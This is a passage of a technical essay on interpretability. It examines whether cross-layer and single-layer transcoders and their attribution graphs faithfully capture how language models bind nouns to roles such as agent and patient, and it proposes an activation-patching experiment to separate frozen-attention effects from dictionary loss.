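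Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. Replacement is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output travels from the tokens entirely through features. Losses compound along a path, so if each step keeps 80% of the influence, two steps keep 64%. For the same prompt, single-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Four steps at 0.78 would give that score, and single-layer graphs tend to have longer paths.

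Both scores measure the amount of influence, regardless of what information it carries. Suppose that in a role-swapped sentence, the words themselves account for 95% of the influence and their roles for 5%. Completeness could then be 0.95 even if all the role information were in error nodes, where a trace stops.

Reconstruction error has the same weakness. The largest CLTs had a normalised error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. If role information accounted for 1% of the variance in the MLP outputs, a CLT could lose all of it while its error rose by only one percentage point.

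**Influence and ablation.** On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed the graph's features one at a time and measured how much later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph predicted. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so the two rankings broadly agree. But the comparison ignores sign, so it can't distinguish a feature that strengthens "agent is dog" from one that weakens it.

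The last test applied the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so roughly 36% of the squared length of one was orthogonal to the other. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. This especially matters for roles, because a model may bind a noun to its role many layers before it uses that binding to answer a question, and the graph's predictions would be least reliable across that many layers.

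### Tests against known mechanisms

Researchers can more easily judge how a dictionary handles relations when they already know how the model computes them. Goodfire chose the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it.

The CLT produced relevant, interpretable features, but not all of them worked like the neurons. One of the most influential features was active just before the larger numbers in a series, so its examples suggested "greater than". When Goodfire varied the starting year, however, the feature's effect on the output did not clearly depend on that year. It could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90, so it seems mostly to favour large numbers. Another feature was active only for starting years from about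 06 to 14 and promoted years from 10 to about 30, so it covers only a small part of the relation.

An "agent" label could be misleading in the same way if the feature promoted "dog" whether the dog was the attacker or the victim. The evidence from GPT-2 is limited because Goodfire selected the features from a single graph and measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation.

A small hand-built network gives a clearer example of how a CLT can go wrong. It computes

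- (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP layer works out both XORs, and the second combines them. XOR has the same form as the passive test. If *a* means "the dog comes first" and *b* means "the verb is passive", then *a* XOR *b* is true exactly when the dog is the agent.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. Four each detected one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the real network's result, but the CLT contains no such connection. Single-layer transcoders kept the second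 step of the computation.

Training can favour this shortcut because an active CLT feature can write to additional layers with little added sparsity penalty. In the formula that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Four decoders of equal length make that combined vector only twice as long as one. A separate feature in a later layer would add its own penalty.

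A graph with this fault could go straight from "dog first, active verb" to the answer and omit the step where the model identifies the dog as the agent. But a CLT feature reads and writes at one position, so it can't skip a step that needs an attention head to bring in the noun or the verb. It can only merge steps that come after that information has arrived.

The same team found preliminary signs of the problem in language models:

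- In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders with matched training had similar numbers throughout.
- In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. In single-layer graphs, it was spread fairly evenly.
- When Gemma-2-2B continued the MIT software licence with "sell", the single-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening them changed the answer to "selling", and they worked in a made-up licence too. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which made the answer look purely memorised.

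This doesn't prove that the CLT was wrong about the language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. The single-layer transcoders could have introduced steps that the models don't take. It would be prudent to draw both kinds of graph for role-swapped sentences. If the step "agent is dog" appears in only one graph, an intervention on the original model can test whether the model takes that step.

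### Separating the two causes

An intervention can show whether a missing role is due to frozen attention or to the dictionary. Take these two prompts:

- "Attacker: dog. Victim: man. The attacker was the"
- "Victim: dog. Attacker: man. The attacker was the"

The nouns are in the same order, but their roles are reversed. A researcher runs both prompts, copies activations at "dog" and "man" from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes from "dog" to "man". There are three useful versions of the edit:

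(1) Copy the whole residual-stream vector at each noun.

(2) Copy only what the transcoder features contribute, by changing their activations to the values from the second run.

(3) Copy only the transcoder's errors.

The researcher makes each edit twice, once recomputing attention patterns and once holding them at their values from the first run. If editing the whole vector has no effect even with attention recomputed, the model probably isn't using roles stored at the nouns, and the researcher should edit at another token instead.

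| What changes the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Features, even with attention frozen | The role acts as content that the graph can trace |
| Features, but only with attention recomputed | The dictionary has the role, but freezing attention hides its effect |
| Errors, but not features | The dictionary has lost the role |
| Only the whole vector | Attention heads probably wrote the role as a marker without a node |

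In example A, edit 2 would reverse the answer only if attention were recomputed. If the dictionary had no agent or patient feature, the edit would change nothing whether attention was frozen or recomputed, and handling attention better would not help.

Real results are unlikely to be so tidy. Besides its effects along the value path (what a head copies) and the weight path (where it attends), a large edit adds a term in which both change at once:

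- Σ Δattn × OV Δx

The frozen run measures only the value path. The difference between the two runs combines the weight path with an extra term, so it isn't purely an effect of attention. The researcher can isolate the weight path for one layer by inserting the attention patterns from the edited run without editing the activations.

The experiment should recompute normalization in both conditions, so that only attention differs between them. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalization is one reason their local replacement model mispredicted the size of perturbation effects. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change an answer, possibly because the features captured only part of the mechanism. If an edit at the features' usual strength fails, that is therefore weak evidence that they lack role information. Wattenberg and Viégas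 write that the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the best direction for changing the model's behaviour, which could also make an edit fail.

The perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues cover only the half of this comparison that tests with frozen attention patterns. The other half needs code that makes the same edits in the original model and lets it compute new attention patterns. The *circuit-tracer* library from Hanna and colleagues can produce the attribution graphs.
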